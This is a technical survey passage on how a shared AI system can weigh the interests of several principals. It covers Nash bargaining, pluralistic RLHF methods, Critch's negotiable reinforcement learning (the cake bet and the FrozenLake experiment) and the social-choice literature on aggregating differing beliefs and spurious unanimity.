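Diffractor presents the proposal as incomplete. A game can have many correlated equilibria, some better for Small than others, and the post gives no principled way to choose among them. With three or more parties, it is also unclear what a group could secure for itself, since that depends on whether the outsiders cooperate with each other.

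One commenter questioned the argument that extreme threats lack credibility. Agents that can choose their policies freely may have good reason to commit to a threat even if carrying it out would harm them, because the commitment gets them a better bargain. The commenter also suggested that the disagreement point should reflect what actually happens when bargaining fails, but noted that nobody observes the conflicts that an agreement avoids.

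### Protection through another party's concern

Small may also benefit because Large cares about it. Let *x* and *y* now stand for the welfare of Large and Small, or how well each state's own people fare. Suppose Large's utility is *x* + *cy*, where *c* measures its concern for Small, and Small's utility is *y*. A system that serves only Large then maximizes *x* + *cy*, so Small's welfare has a weight of *c* even though Small's utility has none. If Large's utility has weight *a* and Small's has weight *b*, the total weight on Small's welfare is *b* + *ac*.

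With fixed weights of 1:1, concern has the same weakness in the triangle as a higher weight. It changes nothing until *c* reaches 1, and above that Small gets the whole job.

In a bargain, even moderate concern helps the weak party. Suppose *c* is 0.5 and both states get nothing without a deal. The Nash solution then maximizes (*x* + 0.5*y*) × *y*. Along the edge, *x* is 12 − 2*y*, so the product is (12 − 1.5*y*) × *y*, which is highest when *y* is 4. The states agree on (4, 4) instead of the (6, 3) they would agree on without concern.

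Large now loses only 1.5 units of utility for each unit Small gains, so the supporting weights on the two utilities are 1:1.5. The weight on Small's utility has fallen from 2 to 1.5, while Small's welfare has risen from 3 to 4. Large's concern for Small supplies the other 0.5, so the total weight on Small's welfare is still 2. An official who tracked only the weight on Small's utility would wrongly conclude that Small had become worse off.

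Small has no control over this protection, since Large could elect a government that cares less about Small or is even somewhat hostile to it. If *c* were −0.5, any gain for Small would lower Large's utility, even if Large's people lost nothing. Pareto optimality would then no longer guarantee Small such gains.

### Weighting choices instead of utilities

Economists often cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify judging a policy by its average effect on people. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, argue that this approach can miss how the effects are distributed. They also point out that the theorem shows only that some weights exist, not that each group's weight must equal its share of the population, as in the usual average.

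Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey's alternative combines the parties' choices. Each party has some probability of choosing each option on a menu, and the planner's probabilities are a weighted average of the parties' probabilities. They prove that a planner must choose this way to respect everything the parties' choice probabilities have in common. For example, if every party picks one option at least twice as often as another, the planner must do so too.

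In the triangle, Large would choose (12, 0) and Small would choose (0, 6). With equal weights, the planner picks each outcome half the time, for an expected (6, 3). With a weight of 0.6 on Small's choices, the expected outcome is (4.8, 3.6). The expected outcome shifts smoothly with the weights, and nobody has to compare the two states' utilities. But this planner never picks a compromise that is neither state's first choice, even in the quarter-disc, where both states would prefer such a compromise to a coin toss.

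The same approach gives a reason to judge price changes by their median effect instead of their mean effect. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey reexamine the limits on Japanese car exports to the United States in the 1980s. Among households likely to buy a car, they find a mean loss of about $319 but a median loss of about zero.

Using the median corrects the impression that a typical buyer lost hundreds of dollars, but it doesn't protect a minority. A policy could ruin 40 percent of people and still have a positive median effect. Other percentiles are more useful for protecting a weak group, and Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey's method allows them. If the planner uses the tenth percentile, a change passes only if roughly nine in ten people don't lose from it.

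### Training on feedback from several groups

Developers face similar choices when they train a language model on feedback from people who disagree. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses the reward model scores highly. If developers pool everyone's comparisons, each group's influence depends on how much of the data it supplied.

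*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a single reward model trained on pooled comparisons predicts a minority's choices. GPT-4 played annotators from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted the first group's choices with 66.8 percent accuracy and the second's with 70.4 percent. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy rose to 71.6 percent for that group and fell to 42 percent for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

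Their remedy sorts the annotators into clusters and trains a reward model for each. At every training step, the algorithm finds the cluster that the language model currently serves worst and updates the model in that cluster's favor. The resulting model beat the original in 57.5 percent of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60 percent by the second's. With the pooled reward model and the ten-to-one split, the figures were 55.1 and 45.1 percent.

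Zhong and colleagues developed the theory for Nash welfare, the product of the parties' expected rewards. In their example, half the population assigns rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0 to responses A, B and C, and the other half assigns 0, 1/2 and 1. Each response has an average reward of 1/2, and pooled comparisons can't distinguish them. If the developers record which group made each comparison, they can estimate each group's rewards separately, and both Nash welfare and max-min then select B. The three responses lie on a flat edge, so a coin toss between A and C would give each group the same expected reward as B, but the theory considers only policies that don't randomize.

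In the same year, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, tested a family of rules that ranges from using only the lowest reward to using only the highest. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) explains that these rules multiply each reward by a constant, take the exponentials, average them, and then undo the exponential. A negative constant favors the worse off. Adding the same amount to everyone's reward doesn't change the ranking, so there is no need to choose a zero, as there is with Nash welfare. Changing the units does change the ranking.

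Wang and colleagues avoid repeated reinforcement learning by starting with a separate model for each objective and mixing the models' probabilities, using the weights that the imaginary opponent would choose. Training also penalizes a model for moving too far from its starting point. This penalty in effect rounds off the flat edges, so the weights determine a single policy. In a test with movie reviews, the weights were 0.386 for positive sentiment and 0.614 for brevity.

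A larger test used a model with seven billion parameters and three objectives: helpful, harmless and humorous. With a strong penalty for moving away from the original model, the mixture won at least 53.1 percent of comparisons with the original on every objective. The lowest win rate on any objective was 50 percent for a mixture with equal weights and 46.1 percent for Chakraborty and colleagues' method. With a weaker penalty, the humorous model got a weight of almost zero, yet the mixture won 54.1 percent of comparisons on humor, more than on either of the other objectives. Wang and colleagues explain that the harmless model was already humorous enough. Humor was in much the same position as Small is when Large's aims happen to include Small.

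Srewa and colleagues adjust the weights during training. Each group keeps its preference data private and returns only scores for the model's answers. A group whose running average score is 0.1 lower than another's, on a scale from 0 to 1, gets about 2.7 times the other's weight. In the triangle, a rule like this would alternate between the two corners as each state fell behind. Over time both states would get a share, which no fixed weight can guarantee.

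The researchers tested the method with three small models on two sets of survey questions, one covering different countries and the other covering demographic groups in the United States. The method improved the worst-served group's score by up to 28 percent over plain averaging. In most tests the overall average was also higher than under a rule based only on the worst-served group, but with the smallest model it was lower on one of the American tasks, at 0.780 against 0.823. The researchers measured success against another model's predictions of each group's answers, so errors in those predictions could hide poor service to a group.

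Ding and colleagues ask whose preferences human annotators should label when an AI simulator labels the rest. Their "utility" measures how accurately the training data represents a person. The value of improving it depends on a fixed weight for the person's group and on a concave function that favors people the data represents badly. At their main setting (*k* = −5), an improvement for someone with a utility of 0.6 counts about 2.7 times as much as the same improvement for someone with 0.8. This outweighs the double weight they give members of a priority group. Human labels for 20 percent of the comparisons closed 75 to 86 percent of the average gap between a model trained only on AI labels and one trained only on true labels.

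A rule can also help developers choose among finished systems. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) compares ways of training several agents that share a harvest of apples in a game called Clean Up. The method with the largest total harvest produced 1,405 apples and a Nash welfare of 65. The method with the highest Nash welfare produced 1,353 apples, about 4 percent fewer, but its Nash welfare was 270 because the agents' returns were much closer together. In another game, however, choosing among the paper's own learners by Nash welfare achieved equality by lowering production to the level of a standard learning algorithm.

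These methods depend on how developers define the groups. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) warns that training separate reward models typically requires stable, coherent groups, but people's preferences shift and their group membership may be unclear. Halpern (2026) adds in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that even if a reward model combines preferences in a desirable way, the policy trained on it may not.

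Sometimes the system doesn't need a compromise. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) trains a policy that can give different responses to different groups, including overlapping groups. It measures the result by distortion, which is the welfare a group could get from the best single policy for its members divided by the welfare it actually gets. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that treats everyone alike, so it got about 93 percent of its benchmark instead of 78 percent. Large and Small could use this approach when they ask the shared system for advice, but not when they compete for a single computing job.

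## Negotiable reinforcement learning: weights that move with beliefs

So far Large and Small have assigned the same probabilities to everything. If they disagree about the facts, both can expect to gain by agreeing that the shared system will favor whichever of them predicts events better. The weights then change as the system observes the world.

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) derived the rule for these changes. Critch and Russell gave another version the same year, and *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) added a small experiment. Critch was motivated by the risk that two states that can't agree on what a shared AI system should do might build rival systems instead, and that a race would leave each of them less time to make its own system safe.

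### A bet over a cake

All three papers use the same example. Alice and Bob own a robot that will look at a cake and then either split it evenly or give it all to one of them. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from a whole cake. Neither cares about the cake's color, but Alice is 90 percent sure that the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will see a green one. Each knows what the other believes.

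If the robot splits the cake evenly whatever its color, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Before the robot looks, both therefore prefer this plan to an even split.

The plan is a bet that appeals to both only because they disagree. An outsider who thought the two colors equally likely would value it at 15 for each of them. Each prefers the bet to a guaranteed half only if they are more than two-thirds sure of winning.

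A robot that looks at the cake and then maximizes a weighted sum with fixed weights can't carry out this bet. Since color affects nobody's utility, the same divisions are best for a red cake as for a green one. Giving one person the whole cake is best only if that person's weight is at least twice the other's, so no fixed weights make it best both to give Alice everything and to give Bob everything. If Alice's weight is exactly twice Bob's, the robot can choose between an even split and giving everything to Alice, but it still can't give everything to Bob. Critch and Russell check every pair of weights and find that Alice, Bob or both always expect less than 27.

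### The task as each principal sees it

To generalize the example, the three papers describe each principal's view of the agent's task as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a standard model of an agent that acts step by step without seeing everything about its environment. It consists of:

- the possible states of the environment, and how likely each is at the start
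- the actions the agent can take
- the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state
- the observations the agent can make, and the probability of each in a given state
- the number of steps
- a utility function over whole sequences of states

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and "partially observable" means that the agent sees only clues to the state. A policy gives the probability of each action after every history of observations and actions.

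The principals' models must have the same actions, observations and number of steps, so that the same policy makes sense in both. Everything else may differ, even the list of possible states. Each principal judges a policy by its expected utility in that principal's own model.

The framework also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs, have already taken them into account, and still disagree. If Bob had looked through the bakery window, Alice should change her forecast instead of betting against him.

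### From Pareto optimality to a weighted coin

The agent can again choose between whole policies at random. This mixing assumption keeps the set of expected utilities convex, but now Alice's beliefs determine the position on one axis and Bob's beliefs the position on the other. The argument for supporting weights never required the two to agree on probabilities. It therefore gives a lemma: a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it maximizes

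*w*₁E₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂E₂[*U*₂]

for some weights that are zero or higher and add up to 1. E₁ is an expectation according to the first principal's beliefs, and E₂ according to the second's.

The next step is to treat the weights as probabilities. Imagine a hidden coin that lands on side 1 with probability *w*₁ and on side 2 with probability *w*₂. If it lands on side 1, Alice's model of the world is true and the agent should maximize Alice's utility. If it lands on side 2, the same holds for Bob. The agent never sees how the coin lands. Its expected utility in this problem is exactly the weighted sum above, so a Pareto-optimal policy for two principals is also an optimal policy for this single agent.

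Such an agent learns about the coin from its observations. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each side after some history is proportional to the starting weight multiplied by the probability that the principal gave to those observations. At each step, the agent therefore chooses the action that maximizes

*w*₁P₁(*o* | *a*) × E₁[*U*₁ | history] + *w*₂P₂(*o* | *a*) × E₂[*U*₂ | history]

where *o* stands for the observations so far and *a* for the actions the agent has taken. Because the probabilities take the actions as given, a principal gains no weight by predicting what the agent will do. The formula is recursive: each expectation assumes that the agent will follow the same rule at every later step.

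With starting weights of 1:1, a red cake multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. The ratio becomes 9:1, and the robot gives Alice the whole cake. A green cake reverses the ratio. Other starting weights give these results:

| Starting weights (Alice:Bob) | If red | If green | Expected utilities | With fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | all to Alice | all to Bob | (27, 27) | (20, 20) |
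| 1:3 | all to Alice | all to Bob | (27, 27) | (0, 30) |
| 1:9 | even split | all to Bob | (18, 29) | (0, 30) |
| 1:20 | all to Bob | all to Bob | (0, 30) | (0, 30) |

Alice can thus start with a third of Bob's weight and still get the same bet she would get as an equal partner. The starting weights stay fixed and apply to what each principal expects from the whole plan, but the weight on each principal's expectations changes after an observation.

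Small differences in forecasting skill can compound into large differences in weight. Suppose Large gives every test result a 60 percent chance of being positive, and Small gives it 50 percent. If 60 of the first 100 results are positive, Large's weight relative to Small's rises about 7.5-fold. After 300 results with the same share of positives, it has risen about 420-fold.

Critch points out that this process could feel like moral discovery. The agent seems to learn from evidence which utility function is correct, although the coin that ties facts to values is only a mathematical device. He suggests that people who implicitly compromise between several outlooks might experience the shift in weights as finding the answer to a moral question.

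### What disagreement adds to the feasible set

If the principals assign the same probability to every observation, both weights are always multiplied by the same number, so their ratio never changes. Critch and Russell present this special case as Harsanyi's formula. But it concerns the best policies for one decision problem, which makes it closer to the result about supporting weights than to Harsanyi's theorem about whole rankings. The ratio also stays constant if the principals disagree only about things the agent never observes, but the agent must still estimate each principal's utility using that principal's own beliefs.

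In the triangle, *x* + 2*y* ≤ 12, fixed weights of 1:1 give Large the whole computing job. Now suppose that before assigning the job, the system checks for an unrelated signal, such as a test result. Large gives the signal a 20 percent chance and Small gives it 80 percent. If it appears, the weights become 1:4 and Small gets the job. If it doesn't, they become 4:1 and Large gets it. Because they disagree about the signal, Large expects 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 and Small expects 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, a pair well outside the triangle.

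Nobody has made the machine any bigger. If the signal's true probability is *q*, the states get 12(1 − *q*) and 6*q* on average, which is always a point on the original sloping edge. At 50 percent that point is (6, 3). The extra utility exists only when we judge each state's prospects by its own beliefs, and at least one of them is mistaken. (Whether a party should later have to honor such a bet is a separate question.)

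### The FrozenLake experiment

Desai and colleagues tested the framework in FrozenLake, a simple simulation in which an agent moves north, south, east or west across a grid. They put two goals on the grid. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move works as intended. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to a neighboring square it didn't choose.

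The researchers computed the policy with point-based value iteration, which finds the best actions for a sample of possible beliefs, here 331. They then ran the agent in a world without slips, where it first headed for goal 2. By frame 9 it had made eight successful moves in a row, and it turned toward goal 1. Principal 1 had given these successes a probability of 1 and Principal 2 a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so Principal 1's relative weight had grown about sixfold.

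In a slippery world, the agent's first move failed. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so Principal 1's weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. No later success could have restored the weight, because multiplying zero by any number gives zero. A principal who claims certainty therefore risks losing all weight after one surprise. Principal 2 allowed for both success and failure, and so lost weight only gradually.

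Desai and colleagues also asked when the losing principal would notice that it was losing, since a party that expects nothing more from the agent may be tempted to stop cooperating. From each point along the two paths, they ran 100 simulations in the losing principal's model of the world and averaged the rewards to get its forecast. In the world without slips, Principal 2's forecast stayed high until frame 9 and then fell sharply. In the slippery world, Principal 1's forecast collapsed immediately after the first slip.

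This experiment illustrates the theorem but only weakly tests whether the method would work in practice. In the published conference reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), one referee noted that the problem had very few states and the agent could see its position, so the principals' models were not really partially observable. The same referee objected to the name, because the agent computes its policy from known models instead of learning from rewards by trial and error. Another doubted that human principals would insist on Pareto optimality, since people often prefer a fairer deal even if it wastes something.

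### A flaw in the lemma

Critch and Russell define Pareto optimality in the strong sense but allow zero weights, so one direction of their lemma is false. A policy that maximizes a weighted sum with a zero weight is guaranteed to be only weakly Pareto optimal. The other direction holds, because every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum.

Critch's paper and Desai and colleagues' paper both use the weak definition, under which the lemma holds. It also holds under the strong definition if we require strictly positive weights, because the agent has only finitely many deterministic policies to mix. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) similarly guarantees a Pareto-optimal policy in one of its proofs by keeping the weights close enough to equal that none can reach zero.

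Positive starting weights protect a weak party less when the parties' beliefs differ than when their beliefs are the same. After the slip in FrozenLake, the agent could have withheld a benefit from Principal 1 even if providing it would not have made Principal 2 worse off. The policy would still have been strongly Pareto-optimal ex ante, because Principal 1 had been certain the situation would never arise.

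### What the framework leaves out

Serving one principal and ignoring the other can be Pareto-optimal too, so Critch doesn't offer the theorem as a complete account of bargaining. He lists six problems, ordered from what he considers the easiest to the hardest.

The first problem is that the recursion doesn't account for the principals' outside options, which are what they would get without a deal. The policy it selects may therefore leave one of them worse off than walking away would. Choosing better weights may not solve this, which leads to the second problem, reaching a particular point on a flat edge.

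Both problems appear in the cake example. With starting weights of 2:9, the plans worth (18, 29) and (27, 27) tie, along with every lottery between them. If Alice could get 20 without a deal, she would reject the first plan. She would accept a lottery with at least a two-ninths chance of the second, but nothing in the recursion makes the agent choose it. Critch suggests changing the utility functions slightly so that the edge curves and each pair of weights picks out one point. The principals could also write the lottery into the agreement, since the mixing assumption allows it.

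The third problem is private information. Alice might accept a lower weight in exchange for information Bob has, but the framework has no procedure for such trades. Critch considers asking each principal to state their beliefs as a function of the other's and then looking for a stable pair, but there may be several such pairs.

Fourth, the agent would have to learn the principals' beliefs and utilities, because people can rarely write them down precisely. This creates the fifth problem, that principals may lie. The cake example shows that a principal can gain by lying, although one of the conference referees thought the framework would discourage cheating, since a principal gains weight by supplying a model that predicts well. Suppose the starting weights are 1:1 and Alice pretends to think that red and green are equally likely. If the cake is red, the weights are 5:1 and she still gets all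 of it. If it is green, they are 5:9, which is too close for Bob to win outright, so the robot splits the cake. By her real beliefs Alice now expects 29 instead of 27, while Bob's expectation drops from 27 to 18. Hiding her confidence helps Alice because she gets a share of the green cake and still wins all of the red one.

The last problem is that the model assumes a sharp boundary between the agent and its environment. That assumption fails for an AI system that someone could copy or simulate, and Critch warns that such a system might be open to new kinds of extortion.

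### Earlier impossibility theorems

Economists had already shown that differing beliefs complicate collective decisions. *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) considers a group that forms its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values, then maximizes expected utility. If the procedure respects unanimous beliefs and always gives a Pareto-optimal result, one member's beliefs must dictate the group's.

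Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) studied the problem in a setting closer to Harsanyi's. It used Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, which derives both a person's probabilities and their utilities from their preferences. Under weak Pareto conditions and some technical restrictions, only dictatorial rules are possible, and under a strong Pareto condition, no rule is possible. Mongin and Pivato explain that if two people rank at least one pair of prospects the same way, the observer can satisfy both Savage's conditions and the Pareto principle only if the two people have the same utility function or the same probabilities.

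In the cake example, the conflict arises because no observer with one probability for red and one utility function can rank the bet above both "Alice always gets the cake" and "Bob always gets the cake". Such an observer must value the bet at a weighted average of those two plans. But if we add Alice's and Bob's own expectations, the bet scores 54 and each of the other plans scores 30.

Negotiable reinforcement learning avoids the impossibility by giving up a premise. The agent maximizes expected utility, but its utility function depends on how the hidden coin landed, whereas Savage requires tastes that don't depend on the state of the world. Mongin and Pivato warn that without this requirement the probabilities are no longer unique, so we can't treat them as anyone's beliefs. The coin's probabilities have this defect. If we measure Alice's utility in units half the size, we must halve her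 weight relative to Bob's to keep the same policy. The probability that the coin favors her then changes, although nobody has learned anything.

Another response is to question the Pareto principle itself. Mongin called agreement of this kind spurious unanimity, because people support the same plan for incompatible reasons. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that the observer should respect unanimous preferences only between plans whose results depend on events that everyone gives the same probability. The observer's utility is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, and the observer's beliefs are a weighted average of the individuals' beliefs. With equal weights for Alice and Bob, this observer thinks red and green equally likely, values the bet at 15 each and splits the cake.

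Averaging beliefs can also discard information. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, two people first give three states probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. One then learns that the third state is false, and the other learns that the first is false. Together they know that the second state is true, but the average of their new beliefs gives it a probability of only 0.04. Critch's assumption that the principals have already learned from each other excludes this case, which is why the trade in information is an important gap.

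Taking an arithmetic average of beliefs can also make a group's choices inconsistent over time. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) imagines two gentlemen deciding as a group whether to fight a duel. They may learn beforehand that the second gentleman doesn't have a superior weapon. The group favors the duel if it averages their initial beliefs and then updates on this news, but opposes it if each gentleman updates first and the group then averages. It would therefore abandon its own plan once the news arrived. Dietrich proves that, given continuity and a minimal Pareto condition, a group that updates properly must add utilities but combine probabilities by a weighted geometric average.

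A negotiable agent still uses ordinary averaging, but it keeps to its plan by remembering how well each principal has predicted and updating the weights accordingly. The tradeoff is that whoever predicts best also gains more influence over the goals.

In economics, *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) extends the impossibility to people who hold a set of probabilities because they are unsure which is right. It combines the Pareto principle, which limits how wide society's set of probabilities can be, with a second condition that requires the set to be wide enough. Under both conditions, society can respect everybody's preferences only if they all hold the same single probability distribution. For almost all combinations of preferences, at most one person can have a positive weight.

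Other results are more permissive. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes a 2025 theorem by Kurata and Nakamura that relaxes the second condition. Under the resulting rules, each combination of the individuals' beliefs is reflected by some member of society's set of probabilities. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) limits the matters on which society must defer to individuals, and again finds that society's beliefs are a weighted combination of theirs, with weights that add up to 1. A key step in the proof is that if everyone thinks an event is exactly 50 percent likely, society must too. None of these rules adjusts the weights according to who predicted well.

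### Different attitudes to time

Principals can also differ in patience. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates the problem with a procrastinator who cares about work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and its value halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth of its value per day. Adding the two objectives gives 3.00 for working every day and 3.20 for playing today and working every day after that, so the procrastinator plays today. The same calculation gives the same answer each day, so the procrastinator plays forever, which was worth only 1.00 at the start.

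Pitis proves this more generally. If principals may discount the future at different rates, no aggregate preference that ignores the past can satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, Pareto Indifference and dynamic consistency while remaining sensitive to every principal.

The solution is again to let the weights change. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by its discount factor. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has 0.9. Working from then on scores 2.70, and playing one more day first scores 2.68, so the procrastinator starts working. The mathematics closely resembles negotiable reinforcement learning, with discount factors in place of the probabilities of the observations, but here the more patient objective gains weight as time passes, regardless of whose predictions are accurate. After ten days, work's weight relative to play's has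 grown about 357-fold.

Pitis is uneasy about this much consistency because it lets the first day's preferences govern all later ones. He proposes "historical discounting", in which the influence of past weights gradually fades. In a version of the example where the procrastinator's tastes change over the first ten days, keeping 95 percent of the accumulated adjustment at each step lets the later tastes eventually prevail. The resulting plan is worth 3.163 by the first day's standards, about 1 percent less than the 3.200 achieved when the adjustment never fades.

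He also criticizes the bargain in Desai and colleagues' paper because, if the agent knows more than its principals, a policy based on their beliefs can be worse for them than one based on its own. A robot that knew the two colors were equally likely would still carry out Alice and Bob's bet, giving them an average of 15 each when it could have given them 20. Pitis concludes that designers should try to bring the principals' probabilities together before combining their goals.

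## Protecting a weak party inside a negotiated agent

A principal in a negotiable agent can be weak in two ways. It may start with a small weight because it had little bargaining power, or it may lose weight later because it predicts events badly. Raising the starting weight sometimes has no effect, though it is the obvious remedy for the first weakness.

### Starting weights and later losses

In Alice and Bob's bet, Alice gets the whole cake after red and Bob gets it after green. Red multiplies Alice's weight relative to Bob's by nine, and she gets the whole cake if her weight is then more than twice his, so she needs to start with more than 2/9 of his weight. Likewise, Bob needs to start with more than 2/9 of Alice's weight to get the whole cake after green. If the weights add up to 1, any starting weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11 gives the same bet.

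Suppose Bob's lawyers get his starting weight raised from 0.5 to 0.8. The robot's plan doesn't change, and Bob still gets nothing if the cake is red. The outcome after red jumps to an even split only when his starting weight is above 9/11, or about 0.82.

When an agent makes many observations, a higher starting weight mostly delays a weak party's loss of influence. In the earlier case, Large gives each test result a 60 percent chance of being positive, Small gives it 50 percent, and 60 percent of the results are positive. Small's relative weight halves about every 34 results, so doubling its starting weight delays its decline by about 34 results.

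A treaty could instead stop a principal's weight from falling below some fraction of the other's. Such a floor has the usual defect on the cake's flat edges. With a floor at 40 percent of Alice's weight, Bob still gets nothing after red, but with a floor at 60 percent he gets half the cake.

### A guarantee for the loser

Promising the loser some utility avoids these jumps. To guarantee the loser an expected utility of 10, the robot can toss a fair coin to decide whether to give the winner the whole cake or split it. The winner's expected utility is then 25. The last column below shows each principal's expected utility according to an outsider who thinks the two colors are equally likely.

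| Guarantee to the loser | Winner and loser get | Each principal's own expectation | Outsider's expectation for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 and 0 | 27 | 15 |
| 10 | 25 and 10 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 20 and 20 | 20 | 20 |

Each unit promised to the loser costs the winner half a unit. Alice and Bob are each 90 percent sure of being the one who pays, so each promised unit lowers their own expectation by 0.35. The outsider thinks each of them is as likely to receive as to pay, and by those beliefs the same unit raises each expectation by 0.25. The guarantee is not Pareto-optimal by the principals' own beliefs, since both would rather give it up.

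The outsider can object to the bet without forecasting the color, because the bet gives the two principals 30 units between them whichever color the robot sees, while an even split gives them 40. In *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) call an allocation belief-neutral inefficient if it is inefficient under every weighted average of the parties' beliefs.

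The cake bet fails this test even by Alice's beliefs, under which it gives her an expected 27 and Bob 3. A robot that ignored the color, gave Alice the whole cake with 70 percent probability and otherwise split it would also give her 27 but give Bob 6. Bob would refuse this robot because he expects 27 from the bet.

In slides from 2012, Brunnermeier and colleagues illustrate the problem with two economists who bet $100 on whether a pillow has natural or artificial filling. Each is 90 percent sure of winning. To settle the bet they have to cut the pillow open, and they share the $50 cost of replacing it. Each expects to gain $55, although together they are certain to lose $50.

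The guarantee also scores higher than the bet under a more cautious test. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a criterion for deciding when restrictions such as borrowing limits are desirable. It scores each arrangement by the lowest expected utility that anyone gets under any belief in a given range. If the chance of red could be anything from 10 to 90 percent, the bet scores 3, the guarantee of 10 scores 11.5 and the even split scores 20.

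### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Alice and Bob agree on the bet only because they disagree about the color. Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, that such agreement gives an observer no reason to endorse what the parties want. His example is a poor country where everybody wants a bridge to a richer, fast-growing neighbor. One group wants the bridge because it expects a large influx of foreign goods and people to end the old way of life. The other wants it because it expects only a little extra trade, which would let the old way of life survive.

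Mongin argues that an observer needs reasons for a judgment, and that people's bare preferences are not reasons. An observer who may consult only the people concerned must therefore rely on their reasons. In the bridge example those reasons contradict each other, and the observer has no basis for choosing between them, so the observer has no obligation to support or oppose the bridge.

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004), Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler make the same point with two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, −5 to dying and 0 to calling it off, so each agrees only because he is more than five-sixths sure of winning, and at least one of them must be wrong. The paper's restricted Pareto principle applies only when everyone assigns the same probabilities to a plan's results, so it doesn't cover the duel. Like Mongin, Gilboa and his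 coauthors conclude only that the gentlemen's agreement can't justify the duel, not that society should stop it.

Voters can make the same mistake when they choose a constitution. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), some people want to pass an amendment and others want to block it, and each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters agree with it. Everyone therefore supports a two-thirds rule. Large and Small could likewise agree on a voting rule for their shared system because each expects to win the votes.

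Checking that the parties agree on the odds doesn't rule out every mistaken agreement. Mongin and Pivato return to their example of two people who would know that the second of three states is true if they pooled their information. Suppose a plan would succeed only in the other two states. Both people give it a 96 percent chance of success, so the restricted principle requires the observer to approve it, although it is certain to fail.

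### The no-betting condition

A later proposal requires that the parties *could* have agreed for the same reason. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) counts a change as an improvement only if everyone it affects prefers it and there is a single belief, not necessarily held by any of them, under which they would all prefer it.

The paper's example of a trade that passes the test is an investment in a start-up. Agnes thinks her company has a 90 percent chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own money. Barry thinks the chance is only 30 percent, but he is willing to put up $1 million for half of a possible $10 million profit. If both held Agnes's belief, they would still want the deal, because it moves risk from Agnes to Barry, who doesn't mind it. A bet on next year's oil price fails the test, because no single probability could make both sides expect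 to gain.

Moving from an even split to the cake bet fails too. Alice gains only if the chance of red is above two-thirds, and Bob gains only if it is below one-third. Adding a guarantee of 10 leaves these thresholds the same, so it doesn't help.

However, the bet passes if the alternative is that the talks collapse and leave each principal with 12, because both would then prefer the bet at any chance of red between 40 and 60 percent. The condition also doesn't rank the even split above the bet, since Alice and Bob both prefer the bet. It only removes the argument that a designer must offer the bet because both principals want it.

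An auditor can apply this test without knowing what anybody believes. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a financial regulator that requires traders to present one belief under which none of them loses. The overseers of a shared AI system could ask the same of its principals, but the overseers would need to know the principals' utilities.

The test has a loophole, which its inventors acknowledge. Suppose the contract also mentions a blue cake, which Alice and Bob both consider impossible, and promises each a whole cake if it appears. If blue had a 50 percent chance and the other colors 25 percent each, both would expect 22.5, so the bet passes. Limiting the test to weighted averages of the parties' actual beliefs would close this loophole, but it would also exclude the possibility that both are wrong about blue. In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the condition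 may be too narrow for people without precise probabilities.

### The case for allowing the bet

Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still want to bet, so overriding them looks paternalistic. In *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, Duffie (2014) asks whether society should ever stop a trade that harms nobody else, if both investors know they are trading only because their beliefs differ. He also asks why policy should treat beliefs differently from the other things that shape people's attitudes to risk.

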